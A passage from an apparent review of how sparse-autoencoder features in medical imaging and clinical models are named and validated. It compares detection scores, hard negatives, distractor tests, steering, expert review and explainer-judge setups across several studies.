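In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) ask what makes an internal representation stand for cats rather than for "cat-shaped things". Similarly, a feature in a model that reads radiographs might respond to fluid or to anything that looks like fluid. A feature's name can describe an appearance, a finding, a diagnosis or a cause, and each of these requires more evidence than the one before.

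| Level | Example | Why the previous level is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | White area at the base of a lung | |
| Finding | Pleural effusion | Pneumonia can also make the area white |
| Diagnosis | Heart failure | Infection and cancer can also produce an effusion |
| Cause | Earlier heart attack | Valve disease can also lead to heart failure |

If a feature activates on pleural effusions whatever their cause, "pleural effusion" is a better name for it than "heart failure". The feature also activates for patients whose effusion comes from cancer, and it doesn't activate for patients who have heart failure without an effusion.

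Clinicians object to names that claim too much. In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on models that predict outcomes such as death from the first 48 hours of intensive care records. A language model named the features, and four experienced clinicians each rated the same 30 names from 1 to 5. Their average ratings were high, from 4.07 to 4.40, but they often disagreed about which names were good. Agreement between them was 0.11 to 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

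Six of the names got a rating of 2 or lower from at least one clinician. A common problem was that the name specified a cause the data couldn't establish. "Cardiogenic Shock", for example, means that the heart is failing to pump enough blood, but the measurements linked to the feature couldn't distinguish this from other kinds of shock. Another name from the same study, "Vasopressor-Dependent Hyperlactatemia", describes a high level of lactate in the blood of a patient who needs drugs to raise blood pressure, without specifying why the patient is in shock.

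A similar change would help with the chest pain feature from Metzger and colleagues. Physicians who would name it after different diagnoses could probably all accept "chest pain and cardiac tests".

The right level also depends on the model's input. The model that Antal and colleagues studied takes diagnosis codes as input, so a feature named "reflux" may respond to the code whether or not the patient has reflux. For this model, the recorded code corresponds to appearance in an image. Some of the 7,712 features in their catalogue reflect recording practices rather than disease.

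### Features that medicine has no word for

A feature may have no established term at any of these levels. Medical vocabularies contain terms for what clinicians have needed to record, while an SAE learns whatever helps it rebuild a model's activity. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) identifies the relation between features and human concepts as an important open question for interpretability.

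A feature can have a recognisable pattern even if no word exists for it. To test this, researchers could show radiologists some activating and non-activating images, then ask them to sort new ones. If the radiologists succeed, the feature captures something they can see, and they can agree on a new term for it.

A precise rule can also replace a name. Antal and colleagues searched for rules that use the diagnosis, its date, the person's age and sex, and other parts of the medical history to predict when a feature activates. They built the rules from some people's records and tested them on other people's. Such a rule can be accurate without corresponding to any disease, but a long one may be hard for a clinician to remember or apply.

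Yeo and colleagues treat names as secondary. They define a concept as a weighted set of clinical variables and the periods in which it is active, and describe labels as "post-hoc validation, not the concept definition itself". On this view, researchers can replace a bad label without changing the concept, and two groups can compare features even if they name them differently.

The feature that Yeo and colleagues call "Severe Metabolic Acidosis" combines two measures of excess acid in the blood with a type of insulin, which appears in the definition but not in the name. They suggest that diabetic patients may explain the link, but they do not know whether it is medically meaningful or an accident of the data. Another feature, "Sustained Hemodynamic Stability", gives weight to a blood marker of heart strain that nobody had measured in any of the example patients. A definition based on behaviour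 can therefore include parts that clinicians cannot check against the record.

Even if behaviour defines a feature, readers rely on its label, which can be false. Yeo and colleagues used their features to generate written explanations of individual predictions, and a judge model compared these with explanations based on lists of important measurements. The feature-based explanations did better on concept-level reasoning, but they had no clear advantage once the researchers removed the labels. Checking a label validates it only if the people checking can reject it.

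### How the purpose changes the standard

Williams and colleagues argue that there is no single correct way to divide a network into parts, and that the most useful level depends on what researchers want to do. *Glyph* (2026), a system for scientific discovery from clinical data, allows for different levels by learning broad and narrow concepts in one dictionary of 8,192 features. Some names are still better than others. The counts in the 1,000-radiograph example are the same for everyone, but users need different things from them.

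Someone auditing a model needs to know what triggers a feature, even if the trigger has nothing to do with disease. The name "pleural effusion" would mislead the auditor, who would expect the feature to activate on 300 radiographs when it activates on only 48 of them. "Chest tube present" is far more informative, and could lead the auditor to suspect that the model may rely on treatment rather than disease. The auditor would then have to remove the tube from some images and check whether the model's output changes. Metzger and colleagues consider SAEs suitable for this kind of audit, but stress that features alone cannot establish that a recommendation is correct or safe.

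A clinician looking at one patient faces a different risk, which is that the name is false for that patient. If software displays a feature's name whenever the feature is active, recall gives the chance that the name is true of the patient. "Large right effusion with chest tube" has the highest F1 in the table, but it would be false for 8 of the 50 patients. "Pleural effusion" would be false for only 2, so it is the safest name to display as a description of the patient, even though it has the lowest F1.

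It would still be a poor explanation of the model's behaviour, because 252 other radiographs with effusions did not activate the feature. The software could accurately report that the patient probably has an effusion, but not that the effusion activated the feature. A well-written explanation can hide this difference. Yeo and colleagues warn that a language model with medical knowledge can produce a fluent account from almost any input, whether or not the account reflects how the prediction was made.

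Proposing a biomarker, a measurable sign of a disease or its course, requires different evidence. The claim is about patients, so the feature's effect on the original model matters much less. A provisional name such as "feature 812" may be enough at first if others can measure the feature and it predicts something useful in new patients. For predictive claims, Lamsiyah and colleagues look for tests on new data, comparison with a relevant baseline and checks for confounding.

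Data the model never received can help check a feature's name. Antal and colleagues, whose model had no genetic data as input, compared its features with 12,778 genetic variants. An association with a variant would suggest that a feature reflects something about the patients beyond the recorded codes. They present these associations as descriptive, not as evidence of cause.

An accurate name can also show that a feature is not a new biomarker. If further tests showed that the feature in the example responds to chest tubes, "chest tube present" would be a correct name and a useful result for an auditor. The feature would have little value as a new sign of disease, because a patient with a chest tube has already received treatment.

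## How a name is tested and what each test misses

Researchers test feature names in five main ways. They can have a judge predict from the name which inputs activate the feature, or have it pick the right name from a list that includes names of other features. They can also create new inputs that fit the name and check whether the feature activates, change the feature inside the model and look at the output, or ask experts to assess the name. No single test covers all five requirements for a correct name.

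| Test | Name fits the cases that activate the feature | Cases that fit the name activate the feature | Name holds without a finding's usual companions | Name matches the effect on output | Clinicians can apply the name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Yes | Depends on the non-activating examples | Only with specially chosen examples | No | No |
| Distractors | Partly | No | No | No | No |
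| New inputs made from the name | No | Yes | If the inputs leave out the companions | No | If people make the inputs |
| Steering or ablation | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Expert reading | Yes | If experts also see non-activating examples | Only with specially chosen examples | No | Yes |

### Detection on new examples

A detection test is fair only if the judge marks examples that the explainer never received. Bouzid and colleagues therefore wrote names for MAIRA-2's features using one group of patients and scored them on another. But many studies use equal numbers of activating and non-activating examples, which can make a poor name look good.

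One problem, as with MAIRA-2's names, is that F1 rewards a judge for saying "active" too often. A judge that marks all of 100 activating and 100 non-activating images as active scores:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 100}{2 \times 100 + 100 + 0} = 0.67$$

The judge's accuracy is only 0.5, but F1 hides this because the formula leaves out true negatives.

The other problem is that most features are rarely active. Suppose a feature is active in 1% of 10,000 images, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 (it flags 80% of the active images) and a specificity of 0.8 (it leaves 80% of the inactive images unflagged).

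| | Active images | Inactive images |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the image | 80 | 1,980 |
| Judge doesn't flag it | 20 | 7,920 |

Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is 0.8. But the judge flags 2,060 images, and only 80 of them (about 4%) activate the feature. On a test set with equal numbers of active and inactive images, 80% of the flagged images would activate it.

Researchers can correct for this if they know how often the feature is active. With sensitivity $s$, specificity $c$ and activation rate $p$:

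$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)}$$

The correction needs an accurate value for specificity, which small tests can't provide. MAIRA-2's feature for a raised hemidiaphragm was active on 159 of 500,000 tokens. A judge that made no mistakes on 100 non-activating examples could still have a true error rate of up to about 3% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate it would wrongly flag about 15,000 tokens, and only about 1% of the flagged tokens would activate the feature. It would take many thousands of non-activating examples to rule out that most flags are false.

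Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether 18 evaluation measures can detect missing or incorrect labels. They started with correct labels for a concept, then either removed half of them at random or added wrong ones. A reliable measure should give the damaged labels a lower score. Only F1, correlation, cosine similarity and two related measures passed both tests. Recall, the area under the ROC curve and the common practice of scoring on a mixture of top-activating and random examples each failed at least one.

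A name for the feature that is active in 100 of 10,000 images might fit all 100 active images but also 100 inactive ones, so half of its matches are wrong. Its balanced accuracy is still 0.995, while its F1 over all 10,000 images is only 0.67. But if researchers calculate F1 on the 100 active images and 100 random inactive ones, they can expect only about one wrong match in the sample, and F1 rises to 0.995. F1 is therefore a good measure on the full data, but it loses most of its advantage over balanced accuracy when the sample is balanced.

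### Why hard negatives matter

A hard negative is an example that resembles the activating ones but doesn't activate the feature. Random negatives are often too easy, especially for a rare finding.

The previous section's feature, which activated on 50 of 1,000 radiographs, shows the difference. "Pleural effusion" fitted 48 of those 50, but it also fitted 252 of the 950 radiographs that didn't activate the feature. In a test with 50 random negatives, about 13 of the negatives would show an effusion, and the name's accuracy would be about 0.85. If all 50 negatives showed an effusion, the accuracy of the same name for the same feature would fall to 0.48.

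Two recent papers on language models describe ways to choose hard negatives automatically. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test with up to 50 random negatives per feature and a harder version with up to 50 examples that activate a different feature with a similar direction. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026), which is about descriptions that fit several features at once, proposes finding the features most often active on the same inputs as the tested feature. The judge then compares an example of the tested feature with an example of one of these neighbours, and the score is the share of pairs in which the name fits the tested feature's example better.

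An alternative in the same paper that takes less work is to divide a name's detection score by the number of features that share the name. Seventeen MAIRA-2 features share the name "Comparative analysis of current and prior imaging findings", so their score of 0.50 would fall to 0.03. That seems fair for such a vague name. But two features share the name "Elevation of the hemidiaphragm", and the penalty would cut the better-known one's score from 0.97 to 0.49. If both features do respond to a raised hemidiaphragm, the name is correct and the duplication is a property of the dictionary.

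Automatic selection can also miss confusions that matter in medicine, because it only finds those that the dictionary already separates into different features. If no feature responds to effusions without a chest tube, the method may not select radiographs that show them. Researchers would then have to find these radiographs another way, such as by searching the radiologists' reports.

A study needs to report results on both hard and random negatives. Hard negatives show whether a name can separate similar cases, but their proportion in the test is artificial, so the score doesn't show how often the name would be wrong in a hospital.

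### Choosing the true name among distractors

Wesp and colleagues used a different test for their CT and MRI features. For each feature, MedGemma wrote a name based on five of the top-activating images and information such as the scan type and the patient's age. A separate run of MedGemma then received the same images and five names, four of which belonged to other features, and ranked the names by how well they fitted the images.

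The judge ranked the true name first for 83 of 100 DINOv3 features and 70 of 100 BiomedParse features, compared with about 20 expected from guessing. The names therefore carry information about the images, but the test is easy. The researchers chose the 100 features whose strongest images most consistently showed the same organs, from the 8,192 in each model's dictionary. The judge also saw the same images that the explainer had used, so the result doesn't show whether the names fit new ones.

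The four distractors were also random. If a feature activates on CT slices of the left kidney, the name "CT of the abdomen" would probably be chosen over "MRI of the knee" and three alternatives like it. The test would not reveal that the name also fits thousands of slices that don't activate the feature. Distractors from the most similar features would make this error easier to find.

Wesp and colleagues also used the names to search for images, a more practical test. A language model selected features whose names matched the query "Axial CT of the abdomen and retroperitoneum in an elderly patient", and the system looked for images with similar activations. With DINOv3, it found the right part of the body. With BiomedParse, it returned images of the chest, because no feature was specific to abdominal CT and the language model selected features that mixed CT and MRI. This was a single query,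 but it shows how names that do well against random alternatives can still be too imprecise to use.

### Generating inputs from the name

In detection, researchers take existing inputs and check whether the name fits them. They can also create new inputs that fit the name and measure whether those inputs activate the feature. This directly tests whether the name is too broad.

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) groups the available measures into generation, discrimination and faithfulness, and uses them to compare ordinary descriptions of language model features with descriptions in a structured language. Four of the measures come from the evaluation framework *FADE* (2025). Experiments with *FADE* showed that relying on one measure often gives incomplete or misleading descriptions.

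| Group | Measure | What the judge model does | How researchers calculate the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation | Clarity | Writes texts that fit the name | How well activation separates these texts from random ones |
| Discrimination | Detection | Decides whether whole texts fit the name | Balanced accuracy |
| Discrimination | Fuzzing | Decides whether marked words fit the name | Balanced accuracy |
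| Discrimination | Responsiveness | Decides whether whole texts fit the name | A rescaled area under the ROC curve |
| Discrimination | Purity | Decides whether whole texts fit the name | Average precision |
| Faithfulness | Faithfulness | Decides whether the model's output fits the name | Difference between output with the feature strengthened and with it removed |

Generation and discrimination tests miss opposite errors. A name that is too narrow can score well on clarity, the generation test's measure, because every text the judge writes from it will activate the feature. Discrimination can give a high score to a name that is slightly too broad, because the name fits every activating example and few random ones. Boggust and colleagues describe a feature that activates on famous musicians, such as Taylor Swift. The name "musician" fits those examples, but it wrongly implies that the word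 "guitarist" would activate the feature strongly.

A feature's name can also be tested by asking people to write text that activates the feature. Boggust and colleagues gave 24 AI experts descriptions of 12 features and asked them to write three phrases that would activate each feature and one near miss that would not. One feature activated on "expected to", but its description added that the phrase often indicates anticipation. One participant therefore wrote a sentence about not knowing the meaning of "expected to" as a near miss, and it activated the feature strongly. The added detail was true of most examples but misled the participant. A name that mentions a finding's typical cause could mislead a radiologist in the same way.

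The test is harder to run on images. An image generator would have to produce a radiograph with a large effusion and nothing else unusual. If it was trained on hospital radiographs in which large effusions usually come with chest tubes, it may add a tube even when the prompt doesn't mention one. A feature that responds only to tubes would then activate, and the test would wrongly support the name "large effusion".

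### When the measures disagree

A name can score well on one measure and badly on another. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that helps researchers use such disagreements to find out what went wrong. For example, a high detection score with a low fuzzing score suggests that the name describes the general context but misses the specific words that activate the feature.

If a feature named "pleural effusion" responds to chest tubes, a test on whole radiographs might also miss the error. A test that marks the part of the image responsible for the activation could reveal it, as long as the method for finding that part is reliable.

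Averaging the detection and fuzzing scores would hide the difference between them. A name that scores 0.9 on detection and 0.5 on fuzzing has the same average as one that scores 0.7 on both, but the first probably needs a more specific description, while the second may have a weakness that neither score shows.

### Steering and ablation

Researchers have to change a feature to find out what it does to a model's output, because no measure based on inputs can show this. Steering adds the feature's direction to the model's activations, and ablation sets the feature to zero.

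Bouzid and colleagues steered MAIRA-2 with 67 features. They chose features with good names or frequent activations to find out how well steering could work at best. They multiplied each feature's direction by 10, added it at every token and generated reports for 7,906 studies. GPT-4o compared each report with the unsteered version, scoring changes related to the feature's name as on-target and all other important changes as off-target.

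The results were poor. Even the most successful feature produced on-target changes without off-target ones in only 11.3% of reports. Across all features, about 35% of reports didn't change noticeably. A feature named for pleural effusions produced both kinds of change in 27.4% of reports. One of these steered reports gained a small effusion, as intended, but also a possible partial collapse of the lung. The two often occur together, so some off-target changes reflect real medical associations.

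Some steering results are harder to explain. One feature, named "Immediate notification of findings by telephone upon discovery", had an F1 of 0.86. Steering with it almost never produced text about telephone calls, but it changed more than half of the reports in other ways. One report gained a small pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and a second effusion. An error like this in a real report could lead to unnecessary treatment.

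Radiologists usually telephone about urgent findings, so the feature may represent something like "there is an urgent finding here". This would explain both the text that activates it and the pneumothorax. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by checking whether most of the findings that steering adds are urgent. If they are, the name describes one consequence of what the feature represents.

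When a model produces only a vector, researchers need another model to show the effect of changing a feature. Abdulaal and colleagues trained an image generator to draw a chest radiograph from their image model's vector. They then changed one feature, rebuilt the vector and generated a new radiograph, called a counterfactual image. Raising the pacemaker feature added a pacemaker to the radiograph, and lowering it again removed the pacemaker. Changing a feature for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) made the heart larger or smaller.

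These pictures are easier to check than a score, and they suggest that each direction carries the information in its name. But the researchers picked the two features by looking through the strongest images, and they judged the results by eye. The pictures also depend on the image generator, which was trained on the same collection of radiographs. If pacemakers in that collection usually appear with other signs of heart disease, the generator might add those signs even if the feature doesn't represent them.

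Steering can be useful without naming the features. In *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) steered three models that write radiology reports. They first removed candidate features one at a time on 100 validation cases and counted the errors in the resulting reports. They then suppressed features whose removal had reduced errors and strengthened those whose removal had increased them.

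Steering raised a combined score for report quality by 5.4%, 7.2% and 17.0% in the three models. But on the main test set, reports from RadVLM, the model studied most closely, missed 654 fewer findings and contained 1,112 more false ones, and total significant errors rose from 15,379 to 16,014. RadVLM's quality score still improved because the formula gives extra credit for recovered findings. On a second collection of radiographs, its total errors fell by 713.

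This study measured the effects of single features. For 80 of 500 features in one layer, removing the feature made the model report fewer false findings but miss more real ones. Such a feature may simply make the model more likely to report findings in general. A name based on the inputs, such as "small effusion", could be accurate without describing this effect.

### Does failed steering refute a name?

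A failed steering test counts against a claim about a feature's effect only if the method could have revealed that effect. It doesn't refute a name that only describes what activates the feature.

There are several reasons to doubt the method used on MAIRA-2. Bouzid and colleagues point out that adding "pleural effusion" to a report that already describes effusions in both lungs should change nothing, so some apparent failures are correct behaviour. Their method also added the direction at the same strength to every token, including those in the prompt. They suggest that better methods would choose which tokens to change and by how much. They also cite a benchmark in which almost all steering methods, whether or not they used SAEs, did much worse than prompting or fine-tuning the model.

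Nooralahzadeh and colleagues make a smaller change by removing a feature or doubling its activation, which leaves an inactive feature at zero. Bouzid and colleagues added a direction regardless of the input, which can produce activity that the model would never have on its own. Any resulting error may then reflect the size of the disturbance more than the feature.

But the problem could also be the features themselves. Bouzid and colleagues say their features may mix several concepts, or MAIRA-2 may not represent some findings as a single direction. They found no strong link between a feature's F1 score and how well steering with it worked. This is weak evidence against the names, because nearly all the features they steered had high scores. Comparing them with low-scoring features would be more informative.

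Two control experiments could separate these explanations. Researchers could build a direction for effusion from labeled data, by subtracting the model's average activity on cases without an effusion from its average activity on cases with one. If steering with this direction adds effusions to reports and steering with the SAE feature doesn't, the feature or its name is the problem. If neither works, the steering method is more likely the problem. Researchers could also steer with random directions of the same length to measure how many off-target changes would come from any disturbance to the model.

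Successful steering has limits too, since a feature that makes a model write "effusion" may still activate on chest tubes.

### What experts can and can't check

Experts can tell whether a name makes medical sense and whether they can apply it. How researchers question them determines what else they can find. The most common method is to ask people whether a name fits the examples that activate the feature most strongly, but Oikarinen and colleagues show that this measures only recall. Radiologists therefore also need to see examples that don't activate the feature, including hard negatives.

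Kim and colleagues compared experts with automatic scores on 16,384 features of a general language model. Three interpretability researchers examined a small share of the features by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. Using score thresholds alone, the system accepted 58% of the features with no coherent pattern as well explained and correctly identified only 10% as incoherent. The experts' sessions identified 67–87%. One author chose the correct answers with the help of a language model's suggestions, so they aren't fully independent. The gap is still large enough to suggest that an incoherent feature can get a good score.

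The experts often disagreed, with chance-corrected agreement of 0.48 to 0.66, and differed mainly in how strict they were about accepting an explanation. One expert read the proposed explanations before the examples and later changed three features from rejected to well explained. Kim and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stick to the first answer one sees. The two experts who looked at the examples first didn't show it. In a medical study, radiologists should therefore write down what the images have in common before they see the proposed name.

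Expert ratings of a finished product measure its quality, but they can't show which feature names are correct. Abdulaal and colleagues asked a radiologist to review reports on ten radiographs, without saying which system had written them. The radiologist changed or deleted 45 of the 59 sentences in the reports that used SAE features, and 3 of those errors were clinically significant. A wrong sentence could come from a wrong name, from a feature that activated by mistake, or from the language model that put the report together.

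### When the same model proposes and judges names

Most of these tests use a model as the judge, often the same one that wrote the name. GPT-4o named MAIRA-2's features, scored the names and judged the steered reports. MedGemma was both namer and judge in the studies by Renzulli and colleagues and by Wesp and colleagues, as was a smaller version of GPT-4o in the main comparison by Boggust and colleagues.

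A wrong name can score well when the same model writes and judges it. In an invented example, a feature responds to skin folds, which can look like the edge of a collapsed lung on a radiograph. The explainer mistakes the folds for collapsed lungs and names the feature "pneumothorax" (collapsed lung). The same model, acting as the judge, makes the same mistake on new images. It marks 27 of 30 activating images and 2 of 30 non-activating images as showing a pneumothorax, for an accuracy of 0.92. A judge that could recognise skin folds might mark 1 image in each group, for an accuracy of 0.50.

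Wesp and colleagues used one model as both explainer and judge, but with different prompts and independent runs so that the judge couldn't recognise its own work. Kim and colleagues also used one model for both roles. They acknowledge that a model may prefer its own explanations, but argue that sorting examples leaves less room for this than rating quality would. Both precautions are sensible, but neither helps with the skin folds, because the model would still misread the images.

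It is better to test a name with a different model from the one that wrote it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses two models from different companies, Qwen and Mistral, which each write descriptions and test the other's. This exposes errors that only one of them makes. Models trained on similar data can still share errors, and Kim and colleagues warn that the same is true when several explainers agree on a name.

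In medicine, radiologists can also label the test images directly, though they wouldn't need to do this for every feature. They could label a few hundred images for the finding in a name, without knowing which ones activate the feature, and researchers could compare those labels with the judge's answers. In the skin-fold example, the radiologists would find almost no collapsed lungs among the images that the judge had marked, so the high detection score would no longer support the name.

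## Names written by a model from a feature's strongest examples

Three studies of medical image models used an explainer model to name features from their top-activating examples. The studies differ mainly in the evidence the explainer received.

| Study | Date | Examples per feature | Evidence | Explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdulaal and colleagues | October 2024 | The 10 strongest | Radiologists' reports, no images | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
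| Renzulli and colleagues | October 2025 | The 15 strongest and 15 from the median | Chest radiographs, no reports | MedGemma 4B |
| Wesp and colleagues | March 2026 | 5 of the 20 strongest | CT and MRI slices with details of the scan and patient | MedGemma 27B |

### Names from radiologists' reports

SAE-Rad, the report-writing system of Abdulaal and colleagues, starts from a vector of 768 numbers that the image model Rad-DINO produces for each radiograph. Its sparse autoencoder expands this vector into 49,152 features, of which about 14 are active on an average radiograph.

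To name a feature, the researchers gave Claude the reports for the ten radiographs that activated it most strongly. They told Claude to find what the reports have in common, reason step by step and finish with one precise description. Claude could join several elements with "and" but not with "or", and it had to rely on the reports alone.

The paper prints one of Claude's answers in full. The answer lists eight of the ten reports as describing an enlarged heart or an enlarged outline of the heart and its surroundings, though its summary counts seven. Five of these eight also describe an abnormal aorta, the body's main artery. Claude named the feature "an enlarged cardiac silhouette (cardiomegaly) in conjunction with thoracic aortic abnormalities". This name fits only five of the ten strongest examples, while "enlarged heart" would fit eight. The feature might also respond to either abnormality,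 but Claude was not allowed to use "or" in the name.

Two of the ten reports mention neither the heart nor the aorta, but either may have been abnormal, because radiologists leave things out. Abdulaal and colleagues describe one case in which a dialysis catheter was visible on the radiograph but missing from the report, and another in which the report didn't mention that the heart was a normal size. They note that the level of detail probably depends on the reason for the examination, the patient's history and how urgent the request is. An explainer given only the reports can't distinguish an absent catheter from one the radiologist didn't mention.

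Reports also contain phrases that fit almost every patient. One feature description in the paper is "the absence of pneumothorax". Radiologists routinely write that they see no pneumothorax, so ten reports could share this phrase whatever the feature responds to. The prompt included no reports for non-activating radiographs, so the explainer could not check whether the phrase was more common in reports for activating ones.

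This lack of detail may limit how fine a dictionary can usefully be. Abdulaal and colleagues compared dictionaries of three sizes by the quality of the finished reports. They measured quality with RadFact, in which a language model checks whether each sentence of one report follows from the other report. The last column is estimated from 239,931 training images and the average number of active features.

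| Expansion | Features | Variation rebuilt | RadFact F1 | Training images per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×32 | 24,576 | 79.2% | 29.5 | About 147 |
| ×64 | 49,152 | 84.3% | 33.8 | About 66 |
| ×128 | 98,304 | 90.9% | 32.2 | About 29 |

The largest dictionary rebuilt the activity best but led to worse reports than the middle one. The researchers suggest that its features may be too fine-grained to describe accurately, because the reports lack the necessary detail. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak, since the comparison covered only 60 radiographs and the drop was less than two points. Also, among three SAEs with more active features per image, the one with the smallest dictionary did slightly better than the others.

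Abdulaal and colleagues tested the feature names only by scoring the reports that Claude compiled from them. On the full test set, these reports had a RadFact F1 of 37.2, compared with 30.0 for a baseline that copied the report of the most similar training image, so many of the names probably carry correct information. But Claude could also use the reason for the examination and up to three earlier reports on the same patient. In the comparison with 60 radiographs, adding this text raised F1 from 32.7 to 38.5, so the score doesn't measure the names alone.

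The reader study described earlier also evaluated finished reports rather than feature names. The radiologist reviewed reports that SAE-Rad, the model CheXagent and the copying baseline produced for the same ten radiographs.

| Source of the report | Sentences changed or deleted | Errors with significant clinical impact |
|---|---|---|
| SAE-Rad | 76% | 3 |
| CheXagent | 84% | 8 |
| Copied from the most similar image | 80% | 5 |

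SAE-Rad did best, but with ten radiographs these differences could be chance.

### Names from the images

Renzulli and colleagues gave the explainer the radiographs themselves, so a name could include things that radiologists seldom write down. About 30% of their 8,192 features never activate, leaving roughly 5,700. The best of their 21 names, "Severe pulmonary edema with significant air trapping and subcutaneous emphysema" (fluid in the lungs, trapped air and air under the skin), scored 0.82.

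MedCLIP's original dimensions produced only two names with an accuracy above 70%, compared with 21 from the SAE's features. The researchers treat this as evidence that the SAE helps, but the SAE may have produced more good names mainly because it had more features to try. Two of MedCLIP's 512 dimensions is 0.39%, and 21 of the SAE's 5,700 features is 0.37%. Both rates are rough because the appendix doesn't give the number of features or dimensions that the researchers scored, and they removed duplicate names from the list of 21.

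Some names would also pass by luck. A judge that flipped a coin for each of the 60 test images would have about a 0.13% chance of getting at least 42 right, an accuracy of 0.70. Over 5,700 features, that gives about eight lucky passes, nearly all at 0.70 or 0.72. Ten of the 21 names have one of these two scores. The other 11 scored 0.73 or more, which only about one feature would reach by luck, so most of these 11 probably describe something real.

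A shuffled control can measure luck more directly than this calculation, by scoring names on images from the wrong features and counting how many still pass. It would also cover rare features, whose names are more likely to pass by luck. If a feature had fewer than 30 activating images, Renzulli and colleagues drew some of them more than once, so a feature with five would have each image counted about six times.

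A correct name can also fail a test if the model judging it reads radiographs poorly. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight AI systems yes-or-no questions about radiographs. On questions that need the image, MedGemma 1.5 4B had a balanced accuracy of 57.4%, compared with 50% for always answering "yes". On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the AI systems scored 50% to 73%.

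Renzulli and colleagues' judge was an earlier MedGemma of the same size, with its weights compressed to save memory. If it was about as accurate as the newer version, a perfect name would score 0.57 on average and reach 0.70 only about 3% of the time. Obvious findings, such as a large effusion, are easier to judge and would pass more often. Twelve of the 21 names contain "severe", "large", "diffuse" or "significant". The number of names that passed is therefore a poor guide to how many features have a correct name.

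### Why so many names combine findings

Eighteen of the 21 names use "with" or "and" to join a finding to something else. Feature 3826 is named "Pulmonary edema with cardiomegaly" and feature 4728 is named "Cardiomegaly with pulmonary edema". These names describe the same two findings in reverse order, although the list is supposed to contain no duplicates.

As with the collapsed lung and the chest drain, a name that combines two findings doesn't show whether the feature responds to one alone or only when both are present. Heart failure can cause both an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs, so telling these possibilities apart would require radiographs that show only one of the findings.

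| Radiograph | Feature needs both | Feature responds to either | Feature responds to edema only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edema and an enlarged heart | Active | Active | Active |
| Edema and a normal heart | Inactive | Active | Active |
| Enlarged heart and no edema | Inactive | Active | Inactive |

The CheXpert collection has labels for both findings, so researchers could run this check without asking a radiologist to look at new images. The labels contain errors, but a large difference between the rows would still be visible.

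The prompts may partly explain the compound names. Renzulli and colleagues asked MedGemma to be "precise and creative" and as specific as possible. These instructions encourage an explainer to add details, whether or not the feature depends on them. Asking for the shortest name that fits, then scoring it on the same images, would show whether the extra details improve accuracy.

### Names from images and scan details

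CT and MRI scans produce long series of similar slices, so a feature's strongest images may be nearly identical. Wesp and colleagues took the 20 strongest images for each feature and selected the five that differed most from one another. They gave these five to MedGemma, along with the scan type, orientation, anatomy shown and patient's demographics.

The judge ranked the true name first among five for 83 of 100 DINOv3 features and 70 of 100 BiomedParse features. The average rank was 1.26 for DINOv3 and 1.48 for BiomedParse, compared with 3 for random guessing.

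This test was easy partly because the researchers had selected features whose strongest images showed the same few organs. A name that lists those organs will nearly always fit a feature chosen this way.

The random distractors made the judge's task easier still. Suppose every name described one of two scan types, one of three orientations and one of five body regions, and all 30 combinations were equally common. A judge that recognised only these three properties, and not specific organs, would choose correctly about 94% of the time if it guessed whenever names were tied.

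Wesp and colleagues report that the names MedGemma wrote capture scan type, orientation, anatomy and demographics. MedGemma also received these kinds of information as text, so it may not have needed the images. Comparing these names with names written from the text alone would show how much the images added.

The collection also excludes scans with disease. The test therefore provides no evidence about whether the names capture the distinctions that matter most to a clinician, such as those between a healthy liver and a diseased one, or between fluid in the lungs and infection.

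### Using images and reports together

An explainer given both radiographs and reports could check one against the other. In *CXR-LanIC*, Tang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) designed such a procedure for a model that diagnoses five conditions from chest radiographs. They trained 100 transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a model's activity from a different input instead of rebuilding that activity. Each transcoder had 15,000 units, for a total of 1.5 million candidate features, and they kept about 5,000.

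Tang and colleagues have sorted the 5,000 patterns into groups such as cardiac, pulmonary and device, using report similarity, inspection and manual review, but the individual patterns still have no names. They plan to have Claude Sonnet 4.5 describe each pattern from the radiographs that activate it most strongly and excerpts from the accompanying reports, and to have radiologists assess the explanations in 100 cases.

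In the paper's full procedure, a model must confirm each description on new examples with at least 80% agreement. The 5,000 patterns have not been through this check, and 500 to 1,000 are expected to remain after it.

The transcoders' input combines the image with the text of its report, so a pattern could respond to a phrase that radiologists use rather than to anything in the image. Researchers could test this by keeping the radiograph and replacing its report with another patient's.

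### What the strongest examples hide

A feature's strongest examples often share traits unrelated to the feature. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) reports this in everyday photographs. One feature seems to respond to branches, but the explainer model named it "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms" because the feature's strongest images contained birds.

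Among 300 closely examined features for which two naming methods gave very different results, the explainer gave 125 background features the name of an animal when it received whole images with the active areas highlighted. That number fell to 23 when it received only the active areas, with everything else covered.

Covering the inactive areas could help with radiographs, for example by hiding a chest tube when the feature responds to fluid elsewhere. But all three medical studies trained their SAEs on a single vector per image, so a feature's activation isn't tied to any part of the image. Researchers would need an SAE trained on vectors for small parts of the image, or a separate method for locating what caused the activation.

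A feature's name can also depend on which examples the model is shown. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that choices in the naming procedure account for most of the variation in naming scores for language model features. In one experiment, the researchers drew ten of a feature's 100 strongest texts at random, wrote a name and scored it, then repeated this with four more draws. Medical researchers could run the same test with radiographs. If five sets led to five different names for a feature, none of the names would deserve much trust.

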